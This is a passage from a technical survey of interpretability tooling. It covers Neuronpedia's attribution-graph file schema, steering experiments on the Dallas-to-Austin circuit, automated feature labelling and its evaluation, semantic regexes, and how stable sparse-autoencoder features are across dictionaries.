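The arithmetic is exact only for the corrected replacement model. The original model might produce the same output through different computations, so Ameisen and colleagues also changed features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The results generally matched the predictions, with some deviations.

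### The parts of the file

Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* contains the schema and a form that checks a pasted file against it. The file is JSON with four required parts.

| Part | Required fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| `metadata` | `slug`, `scan`, `prompt`, `prompt_tokens` | `feature_details`, `info`, `generation_settings`, `pruning_settings`, `node_threshold` |
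| `nodes` | `node_id`, `feature`, `layer`, `ctx_idx`, `feature_type`, `jsNodeId`, `clerp` | `influence`, `activation`, `qk_tracing_results` |
| `links` | `source`, `target`, `weight` | none |
| `qParams` | none | `pinnedIds`, `supernodes`, `linkType`, `clickedId`, `sg_pos` |

In `metadata`, `slug` is a short name for the graph and `scan` identifies the model. The prompt appears both as plain text and split into tokens, so another group doesn't have to guess how the tokenizer divided it.

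Each entry in `nodes` describes one feature, token, error term or output. Its type goes in `feature_type` and its token position in `ctx_idx`. The position distinguishes a feature active at "Dallas" from the same feature active at "is", which isn't possible in an MIB edge list. The label goes in `clerp` (the schema includes no explanation of this name). The website can use the optional `influence` value to hide weaker nodes. Each entry in `links` contains the identifiers of two nodes and the weight between them.

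The fourth part, `qParams`, stores a saved view of the graph, which records a researcher's claim about the circuit. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researcher pins the ones that seem to matter to form a smaller subgraph, and collects nodes with similar functions into named groups called supernodes.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) link to a saved view of the Dallas graph in their paper on *circuit-tracer*, their library for making attribution graphs. The saved view is written out in the web address. The view pins 26 nodes: 22 features at particular positions, three prompt tokens and one output token. Nineteen of the feature nodes belong to five supernodes.

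| Supernode | Nodes | Active at |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | "capital" |
| state | 2 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" |

One of the Texas nodes is `16_25_9`, which means layer 16, feature 25, position 9. The token at that position is "Dallas". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so the six Texas nodes there are a first sign of the intermediate step.

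The schema defines the saved view loosely. In the link, each supernode is a list containing its name followed by its node identifiers, but the schema requires only a list of some kind. A program could write supernodes another way and still produce a valid file that other software would misread. If `qParams` is empty, which the schema also allows, the file contains a graph but no claim about which part of it is the circuit.

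### What a valid file can leave out

The most serious gap is that a graph file doesn't have to identify the dictionary it uses. The schema describes `scan` as indicating both the model and the "coders", meaning the dictionary, but Neuronpedia uses the field only for the model. An author can identify the dictionary under `feature_details` or list its web address under `info`, but both are optional.

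The software and its settings are also optional. The name and version of the program that generated the graph go under `info`, and the pruning thresholds go under `pruning_settings`. A file can leave out these details and the dictionary, all of which are needed to check the node labels, and still pass validation if it has a model, a prompt, nodes, links and a saved view. Every node must have a `clerp` field for its label, though the field can be blank.

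The Dallas link shows how it can become unclear which dictionary a graph uses. Hanna and colleagues write that they used a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, or about 96,000 for each of the model's 26 layers, but the graph they link to seems to use a different dictionary. None of its feature numbers is higher than 15,589, and its supernode for capital cities includes feature 5943 of layer 21. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives the same number for a "cities" feature in Gemma Scope, a set of per-layer transcoders from Google DeepMind with about 16,000 features per layer. The link's address doesn't name a dictionary, so a reader who relied on the paper and looked up 5943 in the cross-layer transcoder would probably find an unrelated feature.

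Graph files are also hard to compare when they omit their pruning thresholds. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used graphs of 40 to 80 features at a node threshold of 0.4 and about 585 features at 0.7, although the prompts also differed. If one group's file contains a Texas feature and another's doesn't, a reader without the thresholds can't tell whether the feature was inactive in the second group's run or the group pruned it. The reader also can't recover the pruned nodes, because the `influence` values only allow further pruning.

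Two fields named `node_threshold` are also easy to confuse. The one in `pruning_settings` records how the author pruned the graph, while the one directly under `metadata` sets how many of the remaining nodes the website shows by default.

### Plain and paired feature numbers

Researchers or language models label each feature using details such as the texts that activate it most strongly. Neuronpedia can fetch these details from two places, and the meaning of the number in the `feature` field depends on which one it uses.

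If authors host the feature details themselves, the website fetches the details of feature 1234 from `1234.json` at the address in `feature_json_base_url`. The file name doesn't include the layer, so if a dictionary restarts its count at every layer, feature 1234 of layer 3 and feature 1234 of layer 20 would share a file unless the authors renumbered them.

If the details are on Neuronpedia, the author names the dictionary in `neuronpedia_source_set` and combines the layer and index into one number. The formula is Cantor's pairing function, which gives every pair of whole numbers a different code:

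feature = (layer + index) × (layer + index + 1) / 2 + index

For example, Lin describes feature 14110 of layer 20 in the Gemma Scope transcoders, which is active just before the number 8. Its code is

14,130 × 14,131 / 2 + 14,110 = 99,849,625

To reverse the calculation, a program finds the largest whole number n for which n(n + 1)/2 is no greater than the code. Here n is 14,130, so n(n + 1)/2 is 99,835,515. Subtracting that from the code leaves 14,110, which is the index, and subtracting the index from n gives the layer, 20.

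A program that reads 99,849,625 as a plain index will look for a feature that doesn't exist, so the error is obvious. Decoding a plain index as a pair is a harder mistake to notice. The schema's sample node is in layer 0 and has the plain number 253, which would decode to feature 0 of layer 22, a feature that exists in Gemma-2 2B. (The correct code for feature 253 of layer 0 is 32,384.) A program could catch the mistake by comparing the decoded layer with the node's `layer` field, but only `feature_details`, which is optional, indicates which numbering the file uses.

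### Testing the Texas step

Researchers tested the labels in the Dallas graph by steering, which means turning features up or down while the model runs. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reports three results:

- Turning down the Texas supernode changed the answer from Austin to Albany, the capital of New York.
- Turning down the capital supernode changed the answer to Texas.
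- Turning up a California feature from outside the graph changed the answer to Sacramento.

These results fit the proposed steps. The model still names a state capital without the Texas step, but the wrong one, and without the capital step it reaches the state but not its capital. Lin calls this strong evidence but not proof.

In a similar experiment, Hanna and colleagues found California features with a second prompt, about Oakland. At "Dallas", they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value, in layers 16 to 21 only. The probability of Austin fell from 44 to 9 per cent, and Sacramento became the most likely answer at 30 per cent. Interventions this large show that the features can control the answer, but they are weaker evidence of how much the features contribute at normal strength.

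The heading of their results chart also gives a different prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", while the caption and the text use the usual wording. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so the percentages may not belong to the linked graph.

In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma's graph for the reworded prompt has shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin, as well as the path through Texas. The model uses both the intermediate step and a direct association, so both explanations are partly right.

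The schema has no field for steering experiments. The Dallas file can record that six nodes represent Texas and how strongly they affect later nodes, but not that turning them down made the model answer "Albany". Anyone repeating the experiment has to get the steering strengths and layers from a paper or blog post.

### From Anthropic's format to a shared one

At first, researchers outside Anthropic could read its graphs but had no public program to make their own. Ameisen and colleagues released the code for their viewer, along with advice on training transcoders. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced such a program, circuit-tracer, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski had written as Anthropic Fellows. Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, connected it to the website so that users could generate graphs for Gemma-2 2B without writing code.

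On 13 June, Lin announced the schema and the checking form. Neuronpedia based them on Anthropic's original data formats, and the schema still has the title "Anthropic Attribution Graph". Researchers could upload a graph without using circuit-tracer. Two early examples were a graph of GPT-2 small from the company Goodfire and one of a four-layer model from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on the site by then, and more than 7,000 by August.

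*The Circuits Research Landscape* appeared in August 2025 as a joint report by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. By then the method had three implementations besides Anthropic's own: circuit-tracer, EleutherAI's Attribute library and Goodfire's internal code. Lindsey and colleagues write that these reproduced many of the original findings, though some parts of the graphs were uninterpretable or missing.

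Besides the Dallas example, the work covered several behaviours in small models:

- Llama-3.2 1B has features that track where a clause ends. It uses them on fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where the file may be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. Changing the features changes how the model continues the sentence.
- Models have features for the letters in a word. To rhyme with "bent", they seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a dedicated rhyme feature.
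- GPT-2 uses a mixture of rules to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11.

The replications are not fully independent. Lindsey and Ameisen led both Anthropic's original paper and the joint report, and Lin writes that Anthropic spent significant time helping the other groups implement the method. The agreement between the groups therefore shows that the method can be transferred to other code and models, but it is weaker evidence that the graphs describe those models correctly.

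### How the dictionary changes the graph

The GPT-2 example shows how much a graph depends on the dictionary. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes training cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small to study this task. The task was chosen because researchers had already found a circuit for it made of attention heads and MLPs. The new graph differed somewhat from that circuit. One feature was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Other features promoted larger numbers whatever the year, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

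Lindsey and colleagues attribute the narrow features to the way transcoders learn. Training rewards transcoders for using few features at a time, which they can do by having a separate feature for each small group of inputs. Addition is a clearer case. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that language models place numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show lookup-table features, each for a particular combination of inputs. The joint report describes transcoders as able to "shatter" such geometric structures. A graph can therefore predict the right output on each prompt and still mislead readers about how the model represents numbers.

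The five organisations compared dictionaries by their replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens through features rather than error nodes. They calculated it for GPT-2 small on 260 prompts.

Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. Their graphs can also be simpler, since one cross-layer feature can replace similar per-layer features repeated at several depths. Comparing node counts is therefore risky, because a graph with half as many nodes may describe the same mechanism with a different dictionary.

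A transcoder that imitates the model better doesn't always produce a better graph. In one test, extra training reduced a measure of the gap between the replacement model's predictions and GPT-2's from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Adding a direct linear connection to per-layer transcoders improved their reconstruction of the MLP outputs but didn't improve the replacement score in GPT-2.

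### Attention nodes from OpenMOSS

In the original method, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the attention heads moved it, because the method freezes the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues noticed this gap when they studied how a model completes the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention.

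The gap would be serious for the IOI circuit, because a graph with frozen attention could show what the name movers contribute but not how the S-inhibition heads redirect their attention. That redirection is why the model predicts Mary rather than John.

The research group OpenMOSS extended the method with Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which breaks attention layers into simpler units, much as a transcoder does with MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* gives examples of Lorsa units that match attention heads whose roles were already known. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate graphs with these units for Qwen3-1.7B.

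The schema now has three optional fields for them:

- `neuronpedia_lorsa_source_set` identifies the dictionary of attention features, which is separate from the transcoder dictionary.
- `qk_tracing_results` lists the nodes that most affected where an attention feature looked. Some entries give a node's effect through the query or the key alone, and others give the joint effect of one node on each side.
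- `qk_only_nodes` stores basic details of nodes that appear in those lists but not in the pruned graph.

A hypothetical Lorsa node might carry information about Texas from "Dallas" to "is". Its tracing results might pair a "capital" feature at "is", on the query side, with a "place name" feature at "Dallas", on the key side. The pair would suggest that the model attended to "Dallas" because naming a capital requires a place. An ordinary link can't represent this pairing because it has one source and one target, whereas attention depends on a match between two nodes.

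The new fields are optional, so files without them remain valid. Older software should be able to read the nodes and links of a new file, but it would miss the attention data. Graph files have no field for the schema version, so a program has to check the contents to determine whether the author traced attention.

### Reusing and regrouping the graphs

A common file format lets people analyse graphs they didn't generate. Lin and colleagues describe one tool for this, circuit-motifs, which Michael Kenney built to apply a technique from systems biology. It loads any graph in a Neuronpedia-compatible format and looks for small patterns of connections that recur across the network. In one such pattern, node A affects node C both directly and through node B, as "Dallas" affects "Austin" directly and through "Texas". The analysis needs only the nodes and links, so it works even when the labels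 are missing.

Making supernodes by hand is slow, so other groups have tried to automate it. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate of one to two hours to annotate a graph fully. Grouping by hand also depends on judgement. In the acronym graph, Ameisen and colleagues combined three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered for that prompt. The differences between the features might matter on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods, but none produced all the groupings they needed.

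Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use fixed rules to group features into supernodes. Their program records where each feature is most active in a few related prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". It puts a feature that consistently peaks on "Texas" in the Texas supernode, and one that peaks on words such as "is" just before "Austin" in a supernode called "Say (Austin)".

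They compared the result for the Dallas prompt with the hand-made subgraph on Neuronpedia.

| | Probe prompting | Hand-made |
|---|---|---|
| Features grouped | 458 | 21 |
| Supernodes | 8 | 5 |
| Completeness | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Replacement | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Answers changed to Austin | 40 of 49 | 38 of 49 |

The replacement score here counts every feature outside the subgraph as an error. Completeness is a less strict score that measures how much of the input to each node in the subgraph comes from grouped features, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. Both scores tend to be higher for larger subgraphs, and probe prompting kept more than 20 times as many features as the hand-made subgraph. If the hand-made subgraph uses per-layer transcoders, as its feature numbers suggest, the two also use different feature dictionaries.

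The last row is a better test of the groups. For each of the other 49 states, Birardi and Paulo turned down that state's features, turned up those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and checked whether the answer became Austin. The two sets of supernodes did about equally well. Random features never worked, and choosing the most influential features regardless of their labels worked for at most 6 states. The hand-made groups supplied only the features to turn up, because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs.

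A swap counted as successful if any of several combinations of features worked, so the rates show what is possible with tuning. The method succeeded for 73 per cent of all pairs of states and 78 per cent of pairs in a task about fictional characters and their authors. The rate was 42 per cent for products and company founders, and only 19 per cent for paintings and the painter's first name.

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. They give a language model short descriptions of the features and ask it to sort them. On 100 prompts like the Dallas one, this method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country 97 times. In two of the three failures it missed relevant features, and in the third the pruned graph had none. But the method ignores each feature's layer, position and links, so it discards most of what the file records about how the features interact. Patel and colleagues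 found its groups too coarse to show the known structure of arithmetic.

*ADAG* (2026) uses the connections instead, clustering features that have similar inputs and similar effects on the output across a set of prompts. An automatic method makes the grouping easier to repeat if the authors publish its settings, but the schema has no specific field for how an author chose the supernodes. Two groups could submit the same nodes and links with different supernodes, and a reader of the files would not know whether the difference came from a person's judgement or a clustering rule.

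### One prompt at a time

Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", a programming term for a record of one run. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Likewise, researchers can learn little from the Dallas graph about how the model stores facts about other states. They have to compare many graphs to find a general rule, and the joint report lists merging graphs as an open problem. The schema has the same limit, since each file holds only one prompt.

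Ameisen and colleagues tried to get a more general picture directly from the transcoder's weights, which give a connection between any two features that doesn't depend on the prompt. But millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a strong connection in the weights. Giving more weight to pairs that are often active together made the connections easier to interpret, but it also changed which ones looked important and handled inhibition poorly.

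Error nodes limit what a graph can explain, even for a single prompt. They have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a researcher cannot trace the answer back past one. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. Pinning only the clearest features can hide this problem, because the saved view then looks like a complete path. The full list of nodes and links is therefore worth publishing alongside the subgraph, so that readers can see how much of the answer the error nodes account for.

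## Describing what a feature responds to

Each feature in an attribution graph has a field for a label, such as "cities". Interpretability papers use "feature" for several kinds of object, so other researchers need to know which kind a label describes before they can reuse it.

### Four senses of "feature"

Joshi and colleagues list four things that researchers call a feature: a neuron, a direction in activation space, a dictionary element, and a node in a circuit. The sentence "this model has a feature for cities" means something different in each case.

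| Sense | What the sentence claims | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One unit of an MLP layer is active on the names of cities | Every such unit is also active on unrelated words |
| Direction | The model's activations shift along one line when the text mentions a city | No single line tracks cities |
| Dictionary element | One entry of a particular trained dictionary is active on the names of cities | The dictionary has separate entries for European and American cities |
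| Circuit node | A unit that represents cities helps to produce a particular behaviour | Ablating the unit leaves the behaviour unchanged |

A model might have a direction for cities even if a given dictionary splits them between two entries. A dictionary entry might also be active on every city name but play no part when the model names the capital of Texas.

Most automatic labelling now deals with dictionary elements, so a label usually describes one entry in one dictionary.

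### Labels written by a language model

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries per layer, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. They run a large body of text through the network, collect the passages on which an entry is most active, and ask the language model what the passages have in common.

When a model is asked to describe a feature, the wording and contents of the prompt affect the description. Neuronpedia's older method shows the model the top passages as lists of tokens with their activation values. In June 2025, Lin introduced a method that adds two more lists: the tokens that immediately follow the point of highest activation, and the tokens whose scores the feature most directly raises. It also asks for a shorter answer. Lin compares the two methods on three features of the Gemma Scope transcoders.

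| Feature | Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, number 14110 | "citation numbers" | "say 8" |
| Layer 21, number 5943 | a mix of locations, political words and code | "cities" |
| Layer 21, number 11060 | a 23-word description | "sounds" |

The older method missed that feature 14110 is active just before an 8, because it relies mainly on the tokens that activate the feature. But the label "say 8" also implies that the feature makes the model output an 8, and the evidence for that is weaker. Lin notes that the tokens the feature directly promotes are unrelated to 8. The feature might still promote 8 through later layers, which a steering experiment could test.

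The label "cities" is based on the tokens that feature 5943 promotes, which are all cities. The passages that activate it appeared mixed under the older method, so a reader who takes the label to mean that the feature activates on city names may be wrong. Neuronpedia ran the newer method only on layers 16 to 25 of Gemma-2 2B, so labels from different layers of one graph may rest on different evidence.

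*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared labels based on the text that activates a feature with labels based on the feature's effect on the output, across several models. The first were better at predicting what activates a feature and the second at predicting its effect, often by 15 to 30 per cent. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally improved both predictions.

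*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) defines an input score that measures how closely a feature is tied to its input. The score is the fraction of the tokens on which a feature peaks that the feature also directly promotes. If a feature peaks on 20 different tokens and promotes 15 of them, its score is 0.75. Publishing this score next to a feature's label would at least show readers when the feature promotes different tokens from the ones it peaks on.

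*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes features without using example passages. It inserts a feature's direction into a language model whose later layers have been fine-tuned to describe such directions in words. The training labels come from Neuronpedia, and the evaluation measures agreement with labels from the same source, so an incorrect label can still score well.

### How labels are scored

Researchers usually score a label by giving it to a second language model, the evaluator, and testing what the evaluator can predict from it. The common tests are:

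- Detection: the evaluator sorts passages into those that should activate the feature and those that shouldn't.
- Fuzzing: the evaluator judges whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.
- Simulation: the evaluator predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.
- Purity: the score is high if the feature's strongest activations fall on passages that fit the label.
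- Clarity: the evaluator writes new passages from the label, and the researchers check whether they activate the feature.
- Faithfulness: the researchers steer the feature, and the evaluator judges whether the model's text then fits the label. (This is unrelated to the faithfulness of a circuit.)

Suppose the label is "cities", and the evaluator accepts 90 of 100 activating passages and rejects 70 of 100 random ones. The detection score is the average of 0.9 and 0.7, or 0.8. A label that is slightly too broad, such as "places", can still score well on detection because it covers all the activating passages. It would score lower on clarity because the evaluator would also write passages about rivers and deserts.

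Only the faithfulness test changes anything inside the network. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that a good score on the usual tests shows that a label predicts when a feature is active, but not that the feature has the causal role the label suggests.

The scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the tests. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of changing the dictionary with the effects of changing the source of the text, the random sample of passages, the model that wrote the label and the wording of the label. On Pythia-160M, the choice of random sample accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of dictionary for less than 7 per cent.

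Much of this instability was not visible in the average scores. On the simulation, detection and purity tests, the ten best-scoring features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. This is a problem for circuit research because researchers often choose individual features by their scores. Detection was the most stable test overall, while fuzzing scores changed even when the label was only reworded.

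Some of the variation may be real, since a feature for programming terms should score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. But the scores also differed between two collections of general web text, which van der Ben and colleagues attribute to sampling noise. A detection score of 0.8 therefore means little without the text source, the sampling method and the models used.

### Semantic regexes

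Another drawback of free text as a shared format is that two people can describe the same pattern in different words, and a program can't easily tell that they agree. In October 2025, Boggust, Ren and colleagues proposed a structured language as an alternative in *Semantic Regexes*. The name comes from regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text. To design the language, the team looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added elements until they could describe every feature they examined.

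| Element | How to write it | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}(...)` | the pattern in the round brackets, but only in political text |
| Sequence | two elements side by side | one followed by the other |
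| Alternation | a vertical bar between two elements | either one |
| Option | `?` after an element | the element or nothing |

Symbols, lexemes and fields are the primitives, and the other four elements modify or combine them. Two examples show how they work together.

`@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches a colour in a political context, such as "Green" in "Green Party" but not "green" in "green apple". The paper's main text has `symbol` instead of `field`, which would match only the word "color", but the instructions for its user study have the correct version.

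The pattern `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches the word "a", then an optional colour, then a flower. It matches "a red rose" and "a daisy" but not "the red rose".

Ordinary search software can't run these patterns because matching them requires judgment, such as whether a rose counts as a flower or a sentence counts as political. In practice, a language model makes these judgments. A program can still count the elements in a pattern, and Boggust and colleagues used such counts to show that features in later layers tend to need longer and more abstract descriptions.

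Generating the patterns takes only a small change to the usual method. Boggust and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a short definition of the language, some worked examples and the ten passages on which a feature was most active, then asked for a brief explanation followed by a semantic regex. Labelling a whole set of GPT-2 small dictionaries this way would cost about $65, roughly the same as with free text.

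### Accuracy, brevity and consistency

The experiments compared semantic regexes with two methods of producing free-text descriptions. Neuronpedia's older method shows passages as lists of tokens, while the other shows 20 passages as normal text with the activating words marked. The table gives average scores for 100 features per layer from three sets of dictionaries, one for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma-2 2B, with about 16,000 and about 65,000 features per layer. Responsiveness also measures how well the label separates activating passages from random ones.

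| Test | Free text, token lists | Free text, marked passages | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 / 0.34 / 0.25 | 0.70 / 0.59 / 0.45 | 0.68 / 0.57 / 0.47 |
| Detection | 0.79 / 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.79 / 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Responsiveness | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.87 / 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.76 / 0.76 |
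| Purity | 0.71 / 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.78 / 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.66 / 0.58 / 0.59 |
| Faithfulness | 0.46 / 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.52 / 0.49 / 0.40 | 0.37 / 0.38 / 0.28 |

The marked-passage method has a higher average than semantic regexes in 17 of the 18 comparisons, with a gap as large as 0.19 on purity, so Boggust and colleagues are too generous in concluding that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language. Some of the shortfall may come from the models, which had to learn the new language from a short description and sometimes misinterpreted it. Semantic regexes clearly beat the token-list method on clarity.

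There is stronger evidence that semantic regexes are brief. The median semantic regex is 41 characters long, compared with 139 for the marked-passage method and 55 for the token-list method. For one feature, the free-text label describes "the sequence 54" as a year, time or numeric reference often associated with events, while the semantic regex is `[:symbol 54:]`.

To test consistency, Boggust and colleagues described the same feature five times from different random samples of its passages. The semantic regexes were identical 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent for token lists and zero for marked passages. The comparison favours short labels, since "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers" count as a disagreement even though they mean nearly the same thing. Exact matches are still useful in a file format because a program can find them. The two features with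 those descriptions had the same semantic regex, `[:symbol Advertisement:]`.

Even so, most pairs of semantic regexes for the same feature differed. The language often allows several correct descriptions, and it doesn't specify details such as whether `[:symbol fruit:]` also matches "Fruit".

A study with 24 AI experts tested whether people could use the descriptions. Each expert wrote phrases that should activate a feature and one near miss that shouldn't. Semantic regexes did as well as free text or better on 9 of the 12 features. One free-text label described "expected to" as indicating anticipation, so a participant thought that merely mentioning the phrase wouldn't activate the feature. The semantic regex `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` avoided this problem. But `[:field days of the week:]` led people to write single words such as "Monday", which barely activated a feature that responds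 more to full sentences. All the participants worked at the researchers' own organisation. The researchers also chose features that already had accurate descriptions of both kinds, so the study doesn't show how well people would do with features that are harder to describe.

### What the language can't express

Every element of a semantic regex describes text that activates a feature, not the feature's effect on the output, so the language has no direct way to write "say 8". A semantic regex could describe the tokens that tend to come before an 8, but not the prediction itself. The low faithfulness scores are consistent with this gap, although the free-text methods in the comparison also worked only from activating passages.

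The language also has no element for "not" or for degrees of activation. For example, `[:field musician:]` describes a feature that is active on famous names such as Taylor Swift, but wrongly suggests that the word "guitarist" would also activate it strongly. Descriptions of features that respond to many unrelated things become long lists of alternatives that explain little.

### Whether two dictionaries contain the same features

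A precise label is only useful to another group if that group's dictionary contains the same feature. To test whether features recur across dictionaries, researchers usually train two dictionaries on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. They then compare each feature's direction in one dictionary with the directions in the other, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They often count 0.7 or more as a match.

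*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that most features had no match, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that high consistency is attainable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) measured how often individual features reappear. The results below are mostly for TopK dictionaries, which allow a fixed number of features, k, to be active on each token.

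| Study | Model and dictionary size | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | features with a match in a second dictionary | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 33,000 | same | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,000 | average similarity of paired features | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,000 | features that reappear in at least 95% of 95 other dictionaries | 52% |
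| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,000 | features with a match in both of two other dictionaries | 64%, 56% and 3% for k = 64, 128 and 256 |

The figures of 30 per cent and 0.80 conflict less than they appear to, because the first is a share of features, the second is an average similarity, and the dictionaries differ in size. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share a smaller proportion of their features. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 reflects careful tuning rather than the score of a typical published dictionary.

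The studies disagree about which type of dictionary is most consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK near the top. Paulo and Belrose found that an older type, trained with a penalty on total activation, was more stable, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81 per cent of the older type's features were stable, though it reproduced the model's activations less accurately than TopK.

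Features with similar directions usually get similar labels. Song and colleagues had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how close in meaning the labels of paired features were. The average rating was 8.28 for pairs with the most similar directions and 1.71 for pairs with the least similar.

A good label doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another dictionary. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, whose label had a detection score of 0.865. Its nearest counterpart in a second dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to stray characters inside longer words. Labels for features in networks with random weights can also look plausible, but when Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on such a network, few of the features were stable.

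Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, those that don't reappear from one dictionary to another, still cover much the same region of activation space in different dictionaries, so they are not necessarily noise. Two groups might agree about that region while having none of the individual unstable features in common. Removing unstable features also did less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed.

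Training many dictionaries to check a label takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single dictionary, and ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87 per cent of the time. The most useful statistic was how close a feature's direction is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear in other dictionaries, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

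Within each of the four studies, the dictionaries were trained on the same data, and in at least three of the studies the data was also in the same order. Groups working independently would probably use different data in a different order, and often a different dictionary size, so they should expect less overlap than these studies found.

### One vocabulary or several

Boggust and colleagues suggest that interpretability may need languages other than semantic regexes to describe the effects of features on output, attention heads or features relevant to safety. They compare semantic regexes to programming languages, which differ because people use them for different purposes.

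Each new language makes labels harder to search and compare, which is the problem a structured language was meant to solve. But the evidence from output-based labels favours at least two languages, because what activates a feature and what the feature promotes are different facts. Using one vocabulary for both would produce more labels like "cities", where the reader can't tell which is meant.

A shared record could allow several languages if it had separate fields for the activating text and the effect on output, and named the language used in each. It would also need to specify the exact dictionary and the labelling method, and estimate whether the feature reappears in other dictionaries. Groups could then disagree about the best words for a feature and still check that they were describing the same one.

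## Two typed records proposed in 2026: CircuitKIT and Manifestation Units

Feature labels and graph files each cover part of a circuit description. In July 2026, two groups proposed more general records. Researchers at Lexsi Labs released CircuitKIT, a library that saves each circuit search result in a standard record. Researchers at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan proposed Manifestation Units, which collect the findings about a single component. Both records are typed, meaning each field holds one kind of content, such as a model name or a list of scores, so software can find and use it.

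### What a CircuitScores record contains

Seth and colleagues call CircuitKIT's record CircuitScores. It has six kinds of content, shown here with values from their IOI experiment.

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | `ioi` |
| Model | GPT-2 small |
| Discovery algorithm | `eap-ig` |
| Granularity | node |
| Scores | one number for each attention head and MLP layer |
| Discovery configuration | settings such as 256 prompts and a sparsity of 0.3 |

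Thirteen discovery algorithms can write this record, and a researcher switches between them by changing one name in a command. Ten belong to the family of edge attribution patching (EAP). The other three work differently:

- ACDC removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the result by more than a set tolerance.
- IBCircuit trains a mask that switches off as much of the model as possible while preserving its answers.
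- CD-T splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part, then follows the relevant part through the network to the output.

IBCircuit and CD-T don't need counterfactual prompts, so they suit researchers who have only ordinary examples.

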